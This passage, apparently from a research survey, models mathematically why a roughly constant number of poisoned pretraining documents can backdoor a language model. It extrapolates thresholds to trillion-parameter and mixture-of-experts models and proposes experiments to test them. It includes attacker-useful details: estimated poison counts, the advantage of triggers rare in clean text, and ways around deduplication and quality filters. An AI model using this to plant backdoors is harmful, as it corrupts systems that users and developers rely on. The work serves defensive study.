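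## Mathematical models of learning from few poisons

If a backdoor depends on a detector learned from a few poisoned documents, we can use simple mathematical models to work out under which assumptions the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the amount of clean text grows.

### One pass through the data

A model usually reads its pretraining data about once. In the simplest case, each step changes the parameters by

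−(η/B) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch, η is the learning rate and each g is the gradient of one sequence. A poisoned document with gradient g therefore shifts the parameters by −ηg/B. If n such documents fall in separate batches and have similar gradients, they shift the parameters by −nηg/B in total. This depends on the poison count, the learning rate and the batch size, but not on D, the number of training tokens. A longer run just has more steps without any poison in them.

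So a constant threshold is the default, and one that grows with D would need explaining. The older assumption that attackers need a fixed share of the data fits training in which a learner goes over the same examples until its parameters settle. The final parameters are a compromise between all the examples, and the poison's influence on them depends on its share of the data. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied this influence in image classifiers by gradually raising the weight of the poisoned images in the training loss and measuring how fast the loss on triggered test images fell. The loss fell faster when poisoned images made up a larger fraction of the data and when the model was more complex. Some simpler models classified clean images accurately but resisted the backdoor, because it required a more complicated decision rule than their settings allowed.

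The single-pass argument also suggests how model size could help an attacker. A small shift in the parameters changes the loss by about the gradient times the shift, so a poisoned document lowers its own loss by about η|g|²/B, where |g|² is the sum of the squared gradients of all the parameters. A larger model has more terms in this sum and might gain more from each document, as Chang and colleagues found for facts. But larger models usually train with lower learning rates (η) and larger batches (B), which reduce this gain.

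Souly and colleagues found that more poison was needed in total when it was packed more densely into batches. Taken literally, the argument implies that density should make no difference, since each poison adds the same amount. An optimizer that rescales gradients could explain the discrepancy, because once poison dominates a batch, doubling it would hardly lengthen the step. Even with such an optimizer, the amount of poison needed would not depend on D.

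### Adding forgetting

D matters only if clean text affects the backdoor, most obviously by erasing it. The following model is illustrative and was not fitted to data.

Suppose each poisoned document adds δ to the strength of the backdoor, and that a share r(t) of this gain is left after the model has read t more tokens. If n documents are spread evenly through the training data, their ages at the end of training range evenly from 0 to D. The final strength is nδ times the average share left:

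S = nδ × (1/D) ∫₀ᴰ r(t) dt

The backdoor works if S reaches some level S*. Without forgetting, r is always 1 and the threshold count is S*/δ, regardless of D.

Now let the gain decay as a power law, r(t) = (t/t₀)^(−c), where t₀ is a short starting time and c lies between 0 and 1. The average share left is (D/t₀)^(−c)/(1−c), so

n* = (1−c) × S* × (D/t₀)^c / δ

which makes n* proportional to D^c/δ. If the gain per document grows with model size as N^a, this becomes the working formula, n* ∝ D^b/N^a, with b = c. The data exponent is then simply the rate of forgetting. The reason is that doubling the length of the run doubles the age of every poison, which reduces each one's remaining share by the same factor of 2^c.

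The table applies this to the 21.7-fold increase in data between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

| How gains fade | Rise in threshold count from the extra data | Size exponent that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 0 |
| Power law, c = 0.1 | 1.4-fold | 0.1 |
| Power law, c = 0.3 | 2.5-fold | 0.3 |
| Power law, c = 0.5 | 4.7-fold | 0.5 |
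| Exponentially, within a small part of the run | 21.7-fold | 1 |

Those experiments could not have detected a rise in the threshold of less than 2.5-fold. With c = 0.1, the threshold would therefore have looked flat even if model size gave no advantage. With c = 0.5, the size exponent would have had to be at least 0.2 for the rise to go undetected.

#### Exponential forgetting

In the last row of the table, no fixed number of poisons keeps working as the training data grows. Suppose r(t) = e^(−t/T), with T equal to a billion tokens. The average share left is then about T/D, so 250 scattered poisons are equivalent to about 21 fresh ones at the end of a 12-billion-token run and about one at the end of a 260-billion-token run. The threshold count is S*D/(δT), which is proportional to D. It would stay fixed for larger models only if T grew as fast as their training data.

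The two cases differ because exponential forgetting has a fixed timescale. Poisons much older than T contribute almost nothing, so the attacker has to maintain a certain rate of poisoning. In Huang and colleagues' example of a single unit shared between a common and a rare task, forgetting is exponential, which helps explain why their theory leads to a threshold in frequency. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, would also exponentially erase an association that is not renewed, but slowly. If each step removed 0.003% of the association, half of it would remain after 23,000 steps.

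A network can forget as a power law overall even if each of its parts forgets exponentially, as long as the parts forget at very different speeds. Measured forgetting looks more like a power law. For facts, the retention figures from Chang and colleagues, taken at the midpoints of the ranges, correspond to a c of about 0.2 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one, over gaps from 48 million to about a billion tokens. A constant c of 0.2 would raise the threshold by a factor of 1.8 over the range of the poisoning runs, which is again too little to detect.

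Better retention in larger models could cancel most of even this increase. If t₀ is a million tokens and c falls from 0.2 in the smallest poisoned model to 0.15 in the largest, the threshold rises by only about 5%, with no change in δ. The working formula omits this effect because it gives every model the same forgetting exponent and lets size affect only the gain from each document. The comparison between the two fact-learning models is shaky, though, because they also differed in learning rate.

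It is also uncertain how much the model retains from older poisons. By the end of a 260-billion-token run, most of the poisons are far older than any fact whose retention Chang and colleagues measured. If retention reached zero after a certain age, poisons past that age would contribute nothing, and the threshold would again become proportional to D in long enough runs.

The formula also simplifies by using a single forgetting curve for the whole run. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that randomly initialized language models forget catastrophically, whereas pretrained ones retain much more. The earliest poisons in a from-scratch run may therefore contribute less than the formula assumes. The paper also found that new knowledge undermines old knowledge most when the two are closely related. Little clean text is related to a trigger, so c may be smaller for a backdoor than for a fact.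 The formula also omits the contrast that clean text provides, which can help a model learn that the trigger matters.

### Why an accurate learner fits rare examples

So far, we have only assumed that δ is positive. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a learner that ignored rare and odd examples would be less accurate, even if most of those examples were useless.

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species. Suppose a dataset of n pictures contains only one picture of a certain species. If the species makes up about 1/n of all pictures, learning its label will improve accuracy on about one future picture in n. If the species is much rarer than that, learning its label will barely improve accuracy. The learner cannot determine from one picture which case applies. When many subpopulations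 have frequencies near 1/n, as they do in a long-tailed distribution, the learner does best by learning the labels of all the examples that are the only ones from their subpopulations, including the useless ones.

Feldman calculated how much a learner's error increases when it fails to fit training examples, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each example the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. About 17% of the examples appear only once, so a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

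The same reasoning applies to wrong labels if the rest of the data does not reveal the mistake. *SoK* (2023) describes mislabeled examples as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. An attacker exploits this similarity, because a learner that refused to fit anything as unusual as a poisoned document would also fail to learn useful rare material.

An attacker's 250 documents also provide much better evidence than a single odd example, because what follows the trigger is consistent across them. Adding clean data reduces their share of the corpus, but it also lowers the frequency at which a pattern is worth learning, which is about one occurrence per dataset. By this standard, 250 consistent examples are worth fitting in a corpus of any size, so Feldman's argument favors a threshold in the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

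It does so partly because the learner in this model has unlimited capacity. If learning one pattern means giving up another, the learner also has to compare how often each occurs, and frequency matters again through a condition like Huang and colleagues' utility threshold. Feldman's learner also has the whole dataset available at once, so it forgets nothing. The argument also gives no reason to expect larger models to learn rare examples from fewer exposures.

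*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that studies of both images and language support it. But the survey cautions that it is unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind carry over to typical datasets. The theory is also about assigning labels, while a backdoor has to combine a remembered trigger with unfamiliar text. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument in this direction, suggesting that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of familiar features.

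### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes the question of whether a two-class classifier has room to learn a backdoor. An attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger, labels them as the other class and mixes them into the training data. The learner then chooses a classifier that makes as few errors as possible on this data.

Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which the learner could attach any labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the true rule switches class twice along it, but the learner can choose rules with up to ten switches. Giving one isolated point the opposite label takes two extra switches, so the eight spare switches give a capacity of at least four. The capacity is zero if ordinary data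 fill the whole space and the learner can only draw a straight boundary through the origin, because any movement of the boundary that mislabels a triggered input also mislabels some ordinary ones.

They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero. When it is possible, a sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

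(1/ε) × (V + log(1/ζ))

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and ζ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, because a learner that fits every training example also fits the poisoned ones, however few they are. In the working formula, b is zero.

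This supports the idea that a backdoor occupies capacity the model doesn't use for ordinary data. But it doesn't help the memory explanation account for the role of model size. Once a model has room for one trigger, more capacity lets an attacker plant several at once but doesn't reduce the number of poisons each one needs. Capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues suggest that even the smallest of the poisoned language models had ample room.

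The bound rises with model complexity. For a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and an ε of 0.1, it is on the order of 10,000 poisoned examples. This does not show that larger models need more poisoned examples, because the bound covers every classifier that fits the training data, including very contrived ones, and training tends to find simpler ones. The guarantee also does not strictly apply to a language model that reads its data once, because such a model does not fit every example.

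### A single poison, if it is strong enough

Far fewer poisons can suffice if the attacker can choose how extreme each one is. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example is enough under certain conditions.

In their simplest case, a linear classifier gives each input a score, and training penalizes examples that score less than 1 for their own class. The poison is a vector of length r in a random direction. Its effect on the finished classifier raises its own score by Cr², where C is a training setting that controls how much the examples count. Each of the n clean examples can lower this score by at most CτRr, where R is the greatest length of a clean example and τ the greatest overlap between its direction and the poison's. The poison therefore reaches a score of 1 if

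r² − nτRr > 1/C

With C and R equal to 1 and τ equal to 0.1, a single poison needs a length of about 100 to overcome 1,000 clean examples, and about 1,000 to overcome 10,000. The required length therefore rises with the number of clean examples.

If the clean data have no component along the poison's direction, however, τ is zero, and in this example any length above 1 is enough, regardless of the amount of clean data. For linear models, the poisoned classifier then also behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary inputs.

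Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to networks with several layers, but under stricter conditions. The layers must be wide, and their weights must stay close to their random starting values. The attacker must also know the size of the training set and some properties of the training process. The required attack strength again depends on the amount of clean data. In experiments on standard benchmarks, including the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded every time at strengths far below the worst-case bounds.

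An attacker cannot make a document a thousand times stronger, so the general result has little bearing on text. The special case is more relevant, since an odd string that never appears in clean text is close to an unused direction. Clean data would then interfere little, and a constant number of poisons could work without larger models having any advantage. Size could still help a little, since random directions overlap less in wider networks. But the proof covers a finished or continuously trained model that has all its data available, so it leaves out forgetting between exposures.

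### Trading trigger strength for poison

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) try to explain directly why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. In their model, the clean data form two clusters of points, one for each class. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α in the trigger's direction and labels these points as the other class. Seddik and Seddik calculate how large α must be for the attack to succeed against a linear classifier and against one that can also learn a feature suited to the trigger.

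In the linear classifier, the poison tilts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input lies a distance α in the same direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². The other classifier also contains a unit that responds to the square of the input along some direction. The poison gives this unit a weight proportional to πα², and its response to a triggered input is proportional to α², so the effect grows as πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as π falls, α has to rise as

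- π^(−1/2) without feature learning
- π^(−1/4) with it

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Experiments on artificial data and three image datasets gave slopes close to the predicted ones. On MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and α equal to 1, the attack success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it.

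Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the results of Souly and colleagues, but it explains them only in part. Feature learning reduces the effect of dilution but does not remove it. If the trigger's strength stays the same, success depends on π alone, so the number of poisons has to rise in proportion to the clean data in both kinds of classifier. If the number of poisons stays fixed while the data grow 21.7-fold, the trigger has to be 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times without it. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger and the same kind of document at every model size.

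The memory explanation could fill this gap if larger networks represent the same trigger more strongly. Suppose the trigger's effective strength grows as N^h. With feature learning, the threshold count is then proportional to D/N^(4h), so h = 1/4 would be enough to keep the count constant in compute-optimal training, while the linear classifier would need h = 1/2. A modest improvement in how distinctly a network represents the trigger could therefore offset a lot of dilution. However, Seddik and Seddik do not derive such an improvement. For a model of fixed size, their theory also still implies a data exponent of 1, which is far too high to be consistent with the runs that used half and double the data.

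Their method makes this almost inevitable, because they calculate the best possible classifier for unlimited data with a given fraction of poison, so only the fraction can matter. They tested no fraction below 1% of one class, which is more than a hundred times the poison rate in the smallest of the language models trained from scratch.

#### When a stronger trigger works less well

In that theory, the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the strength in use, as it would be for a sticker on a road sign, and varies only the strength in training. It studies linear models in which the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples.

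Attack success first rises with training strength and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify, so the model needs to give the trigger only a small weight, and a trigger of ordinary strength then has little effect. For one standard loss function, the weight on the trigger follows approximately

φα / (q + kφα²)

where φ is the poisoned fraction of the training set, and q and k are roughly constant when φ is small. This is greatest when α = √(q/(kφ)), and its greatest value is proportional to √φ. So even an attacker who always picks the best training strength loses effect as the poison becomes more diluted. In this respect the theory gives less support to a constant count than Seddik and Seddik's does.

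Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises with training strength, and they observed the same patterns in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. Their theory has no training steps at which a model could forget, and it expresses the attacker's effort as a fraction of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) addresses the separate question of how poison degrades a language model's performance on clean text.

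#### Triggers that clean text also contains

Its most useful result for the memory explanation concerns interference. Attacks work best when the trigger points in a direction along which clean data vary least, because the clean data then offer the least resistance. Seddik and Seddik's equations imply the same thing, since the strength they require is proportional to the spread of the clean data in the trigger's direction. (Their commentary states the reverse, but it does not match the formula.)

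In text, the nearest equivalent of this spread is how often the trigger appears in clean documents. If a feature is 1 when a rare string is present and 0 otherwise, its variance is about equal to the string's frequency. Substituting this variance into the linear version of the theory gives the condition that the poison rate must exceed some multiple of the trigger's natural frequency.

A string that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 12 times in the clean data of the smallest poisoned model and about 260 times in that of the largest. The 250 poisoned documents would greatly outnumber these clean occurrences in the first case but not in the second. If a string never occurs in clean text, more clean data would not add competing examples. Researchers could test this by planting the same backdoor behind triggers of different natural frequencies and adding clean data while keeping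 the model size fixed. If interference works this way, the data exponent should be close to zero for triggers that are absent from clean text and higher for those that occur in it.

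## What the memory explanation predicts for frontier models

The largest model in the from-scratch poisoning experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Some current models have over a trillion parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a backdoor during pretraining in a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so any prediction for these larger models is an extrapolation.

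Studies of larger models have addressed other questions. The Gaperon developers planted working triggers in a model with 24 billion parameters, which shows only that they used enough poison. Kandpal and colleagues tested a model with 176 billion parameters on rare facts, but they counted documents in existing training data and planted none.

### A dense model with a trillion parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. With 1 trillion parameters, compute-optimal training would take 20 trillion tokens, so both numbers would be 77 times those of the largest poisoned model. The poisoning experiments keep the data exponent b and the size exponent a within about 0.30 of each other. If the same power law holds at larger sizes, the threshold count can change by at most a factor of

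77^0.298 ≈ 3.65

where 0.298 is the bound before rounding. The threshold at 13 billion parameters lies between 100 and 250 documents. At a trillion parameters, it could therefore lie anywhere from about 27 to about 910.

This is the range consistent with the data under a power law, not a forecast. It would be wider if the trend changed beyond 13 billion parameters. Even 910 documents is far below the at least 7,700 that an attacker would need if the threshold grew in proportion to the training data.

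With 250 poisons, the model would read 80 billion tokens between one poison and the next, compared with about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter run. No one has measured retention over such a gap. When extrapolated, the lines that Chang and colleagues fitted to retention in their 7-billion-parameter model reach zero after 87 to 760 billion tokens, so a gap of 80 billion is just below the shortest of these limits. If gains instead fade as a power law with an exponent of 0.2, roughly as facts do, the extra data alone would raise the threshold 2.4-fold. The larger model would have to gain 2.4 times as much from each document to cancel this.

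The size exponent may also differ between model families, so a trend measured in one family may not hold in another. Bowen found that larger Gemma-2 models are probably less susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning, contrary to the general trend.

### More text for the same number of parameters

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two dense open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. This is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 214 for the larger, far above the compute-optimal ratio of 20.

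This overtraining makes the attack harder only if clean data affects the threshold. If a and b are both 0.3, the range of 100 to 250 documents rises to about 200 to 510 for the larger Apertus model and 390 to 980 for the smaller one.

The rule version of the hypothesis predicts a more abrupt change, at the frequency below which a model of a given size cannot keep an association. Gu and colleagues' results for biographies give a rough estimate of this limit. For a model with 410 million parameters, the longest interval between exposures at which it can still keep an association is at least 320 million tokens, and this interval grows with the parameter count N as N^1.15. The minimum number of exposures is the length of the training run in tokens divided by this interval.

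This number is about 130 for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, so 250 poisons would be enough to exceed the limit. It is about 1,500 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so 250 would be much too rare. The limit is probably lower for a backdoor than for a fact, though. If it were a fifth as high, the smaller model would need only about 300 poisons.

### Sparse models

Many frontier models are sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward layers contain many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion per token, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens.

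It is unclear whether N in the working formula should be the total number of parameters or only the active ones, which are those used for each token. By active parameters, V4-Flash is the same size as the largest poisoned model but was trained on 123 times as much text. By total parameters, it is 22 times as large. V4-Pro was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per parameter when all parameters are counted, which is almost exactly compute-optimal.

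The table shows what each choice implies. If neither size nor data has any effect, every entry in the third column would be 100–250.

| Model and value used for N | Tokens per parameter | Threshold if a and b are both 0.3 | Fewest exposures above the frequency limit for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion | 20 | 100–250 | 8 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 214 | 200–510 | 130 |
| Apertus, 8 billion | 1,900 | 390–980 | 1,500 |
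| V4-Pro, total | 21 | 100–250 | 8 |
| V4-Pro, active | 673 | 290–720 | 420 |
| V4-Flash, total | 113 | 170–420 | 53 |
| V4-Flash, active | 2,460 | 420–1,060 | 1,900 |

The last column extrapolates a long way from much smaller models, so only large differences in it are meaningful. A value of 8 means that the frequency limit would not be the obstacle. The attacker would still need whatever fixed number of exposures the model requires, so eight poisons would not necessarily implant a backdoor.

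N could be either the active or the total number of parameters. A poisoned document mainly changes the parameters that its tokens use, so the gain from each document should depend on the active number. Retention may depend more on the total, because clean text updates only the experts it passes through, and each expert therefore processes less text that could overwrite what it has learned. V4-Flash uses under 5% of its parameters per token. With 250 poisoned documents in its training data, it would process 128 billion tokens on average between one poisoned document and the next, but an expert that handled 5% of tokens would process only about 6 billion of them.

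This helps retention only if the trigger reaches the same experts each time. The first several layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models meet this condition because they choose experts by a fixed function of the token's identity. Backdoors seem to form their trigger detectors in early layers, but the French trigger in Gaperon relied on attention heads, which every token uses.

Comparisons of sparse models' knowledge do not settle the question. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller parameter scale, but V4-Flash has both fewer total parameters and fewer active parameters than V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports world knowledge comparable to V4-Pro's in a later model that activates at most 16 billion parameters, so the active parameter count alone does not determine a model's knowledge. This result is only weak evidence that the total count matters, because the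 developers had also improved the training data.

### Batches, filters and later training

At Pythia's batch size of about 2 million tokens, a training run of 20 trillion tokens would take over 9 million steps. Large runs use large batches, but even with batches 16 times the size of Pythia's, the run would take about 600,000 steps, and 250 poisoned documents scattered through the data would almost never share a batch.

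With batches sixteen times larger, each poisoned document would move the parameters only a sixteenth as far under plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate. The reduction should be smaller in practice, because developers often raise the learning rate with the batch size and most optimizers rescale gradients. But the model would also take about 2,400 steps between poisoned documents instead of 38,000, which leaves fewer chances to overwrite what it learned. Chang and colleagues found both effects for facts, but it is not clear which would be stronger for a backdoor at this scale.

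Developers also remove near-duplicates from web text, which should defeat an attack that depends on repeated copies of a string but would do little against documents that share only a trigger. Hu and colleagues varied their poisoned documents by combining 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles. Quality filters are probably a greater obstacle to gibberish. They raise the number of documents an attacker has to publish, though not the number that has to reach the model. If 0.13% of planted comments survived, as Graf and colleagues estimated for random pages, an attacker would have to plant about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the training data.

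The order of the data matters too. The Apertus developers reserved the last 1.5 trillion tokens for higher-quality data and lowered the learning rate during this stage. Most poison from the open web would come before this stage, so its effect would have to survive it. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how such a stage affects poisoning. Poison at the very end might have little effect, since Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were ineffective when the learning rate was steadily lowered.

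Post-training gives a model still more time to forget a backdoor. DeepSeek-AI first trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that this model generates. If none of this text contains the trigger or counteracts the behavior, training on it should erode the backdoor only slowly, as ordinary clean text did in the Pythia runs.

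Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest, 4-billion-parameter model, but acknowledge that they could not afford the training runs to confirm this. Their expectation concerns larger models trained on at least as much poison, so it does not imply that a fixed number of documents would be enough in a much larger corpus.

### Falling, constant and rising counts

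A compute-optimal dense model with 70 billion parameters would be useful for testing whether the threshold number of documents falls, stays constant or rises with scale. Under the present bounds, its threshold could be anywhere from about 60 to 410 documents.

If 100 poisons backdoored this model, after failing at every smaller size, the number needed would be falling as models grow; if 250 failed, it would be rising. If 100 failed and 250 worked, the possible difference between a and b would shrink from 0.30 to about 0.19. That would make a constant number more likely, but it would not show whether size and data offset each other or whether neither had an effect. The run would need 29 times as much computing power as the 13-billion-parameter one.

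Whether the required number of poisoned documents rises or falls with model size is not very important for security. Even if it rises as fast as the bounds allow, a trillion-parameter model needs fewer than a thousand. Souly and colleagues point out that even a constant number makes larger models easier to attack, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents.

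The three versions of the hypothesis differ more clearly when something other than compute-optimal size changes:

| | Memorized string | Rare fact | Rare conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger compute-optimal model | Count constant or falling | Count constant if gains per document grow fast enough to offset forgetting | Count constant while poisons stay above the frequency limit |
| Same model, much more clean text | Count rises | Count rises slowly | Little change at first, then sudden failure |
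| Near-duplicates removed | Attack fails | Little change if the wording varied | Little change if the examples varied |

The fact and rule versions make nearly the same prediction for a trillion-parameter dense model. They differ most for a small model trained on a very large amount of text, and testing that case also takes much less compute.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

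#### A finer grid of counts

Adding runs with 120, 145, 175 and 210 poisoned documents to those with 100 and 250 would locate each threshold to within a factor of about 1.2. If the thresholds for all four model sizes then fell between the same two counts, a and b could differ by at most about 0.06. The range for a trillion-parameter model would then span a factor of about 2 instead of 33.

Three seeds per setting would be too few for steps this small, because a model near its threshold may learn the backdoor with one seed and not with another. Researchers could define the threshold as the document count at which half the runs succeed.

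#### Size and data varied separately

Researchers could train models with 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on datasets of 12, 40 and 140 billion tokens, in all nine combinations, with the same batch size and learning rate. If a and b are both 0.3, the smallest model should need about 2.1 times as many poisoned documents as the largest when they train on the same dataset. Each model should also need about 2.1 times as many on the largest dataset as on the smallest. If neither model size nor dataset size matters, all nine models should need about the same number.

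Another run would test for a frequency limit by training a 600-million-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter. This would take about a tenth of the compute used for the 13-billion-parameter run. The number of poisoned documents needed should be between 100 and 250 if clean data has no effect, between about 320 and 810 if b is 0.3, and perhaps 1,200 if the limit for facts applies. The limit for a backdoor may be lower than the limit for facts, so it would also help to see how the attack fails. Under a frequency limit, its success should collapse over a narrow range of dataset sizes.

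Sparse models need their own comparison. Researchers could plant the same poison in a dense model with 1 billion parameters, a dense model with 8 billion, and a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters and 8 billion in total. If the sparse model's threshold matched the small dense model's, the size effect would depend on active parameters. If it matched the large dense model's, the effect would depend on total parameters. The comparison works only if the two dense models have different thresholds, so the text should be long enough for dilution to matter.

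#### Facts and triggers in the same run

To test the memory explanation most directly, researchers would plant invented facts and harmless triggers in the same training data. Some facts and triggers would appear in 25 documents, others in 50, 100, 200 or 400, with document length and variety of wording matched. At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the probability of "Tarnmouth" after "Orsa Velling was born in" and of a German word after "marrowfinch". Using several facts and triggers at each count would keep one unusually easy item from skewing the result.

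Models may need different numbers of documents to learn facts and triggers. But if they learn and retain both in the same way, the two numbers should change by similar factors when model size or the amount of clean data changes. If facts needed more documents in a larger corpus and triggers did not, the analogy would not explain why a fixed number of documents can implant a backdoor.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) is a precedent for combining experiments in this way. It included two of the backdoors studied by Zhang and colleagues in a single pretraining run alongside unrelated experiments. The poison rates were 0.1% and 0.01%, far higher than a test of threshold counts would use. Repeating some runs without the facts, and others without the triggers, would show whether the planted items affect one another.

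Testing retention requires varying when the model sees the poisons. Packing poisons together makes each one less effective, so delivering them in one batch, as Huang and colleagues did with missed examples, would not be suitable. It would be better to scatter one set of poisons over the whole training run and a matching set over its first half, with at most one poison in any batch. Comparing the two sets across model sizes, at the same learning rate, would show whether larger models forget less of the early set.

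The Apertus models may already allow a rough version of this test at 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included a small amount of synthetic poison in the pretraining data for research, and released both the poison and intermediate checkpoints. The poison stayed in the data mixture for the first 7 trillion tokens of the smaller model's training and the first 9 trillion of the larger's, leaving 8 and 6 trillion tokens of later training. No one seems to have published results for the attack. Testing the trigger at successive checkpoints would show whether the backdoor formed and how quickly it faded, although the two runs also differed in batch size and data order.

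These models would also provide a test of the string version. Their developers left about 2% of tokens out of the training loss to prevent verbatim memorization, and they report that this suppressed recitation even after 128 exposures. If the trigger still works in a model that cannot recite the poisoned text, the backdoor does not depend on reciting it.
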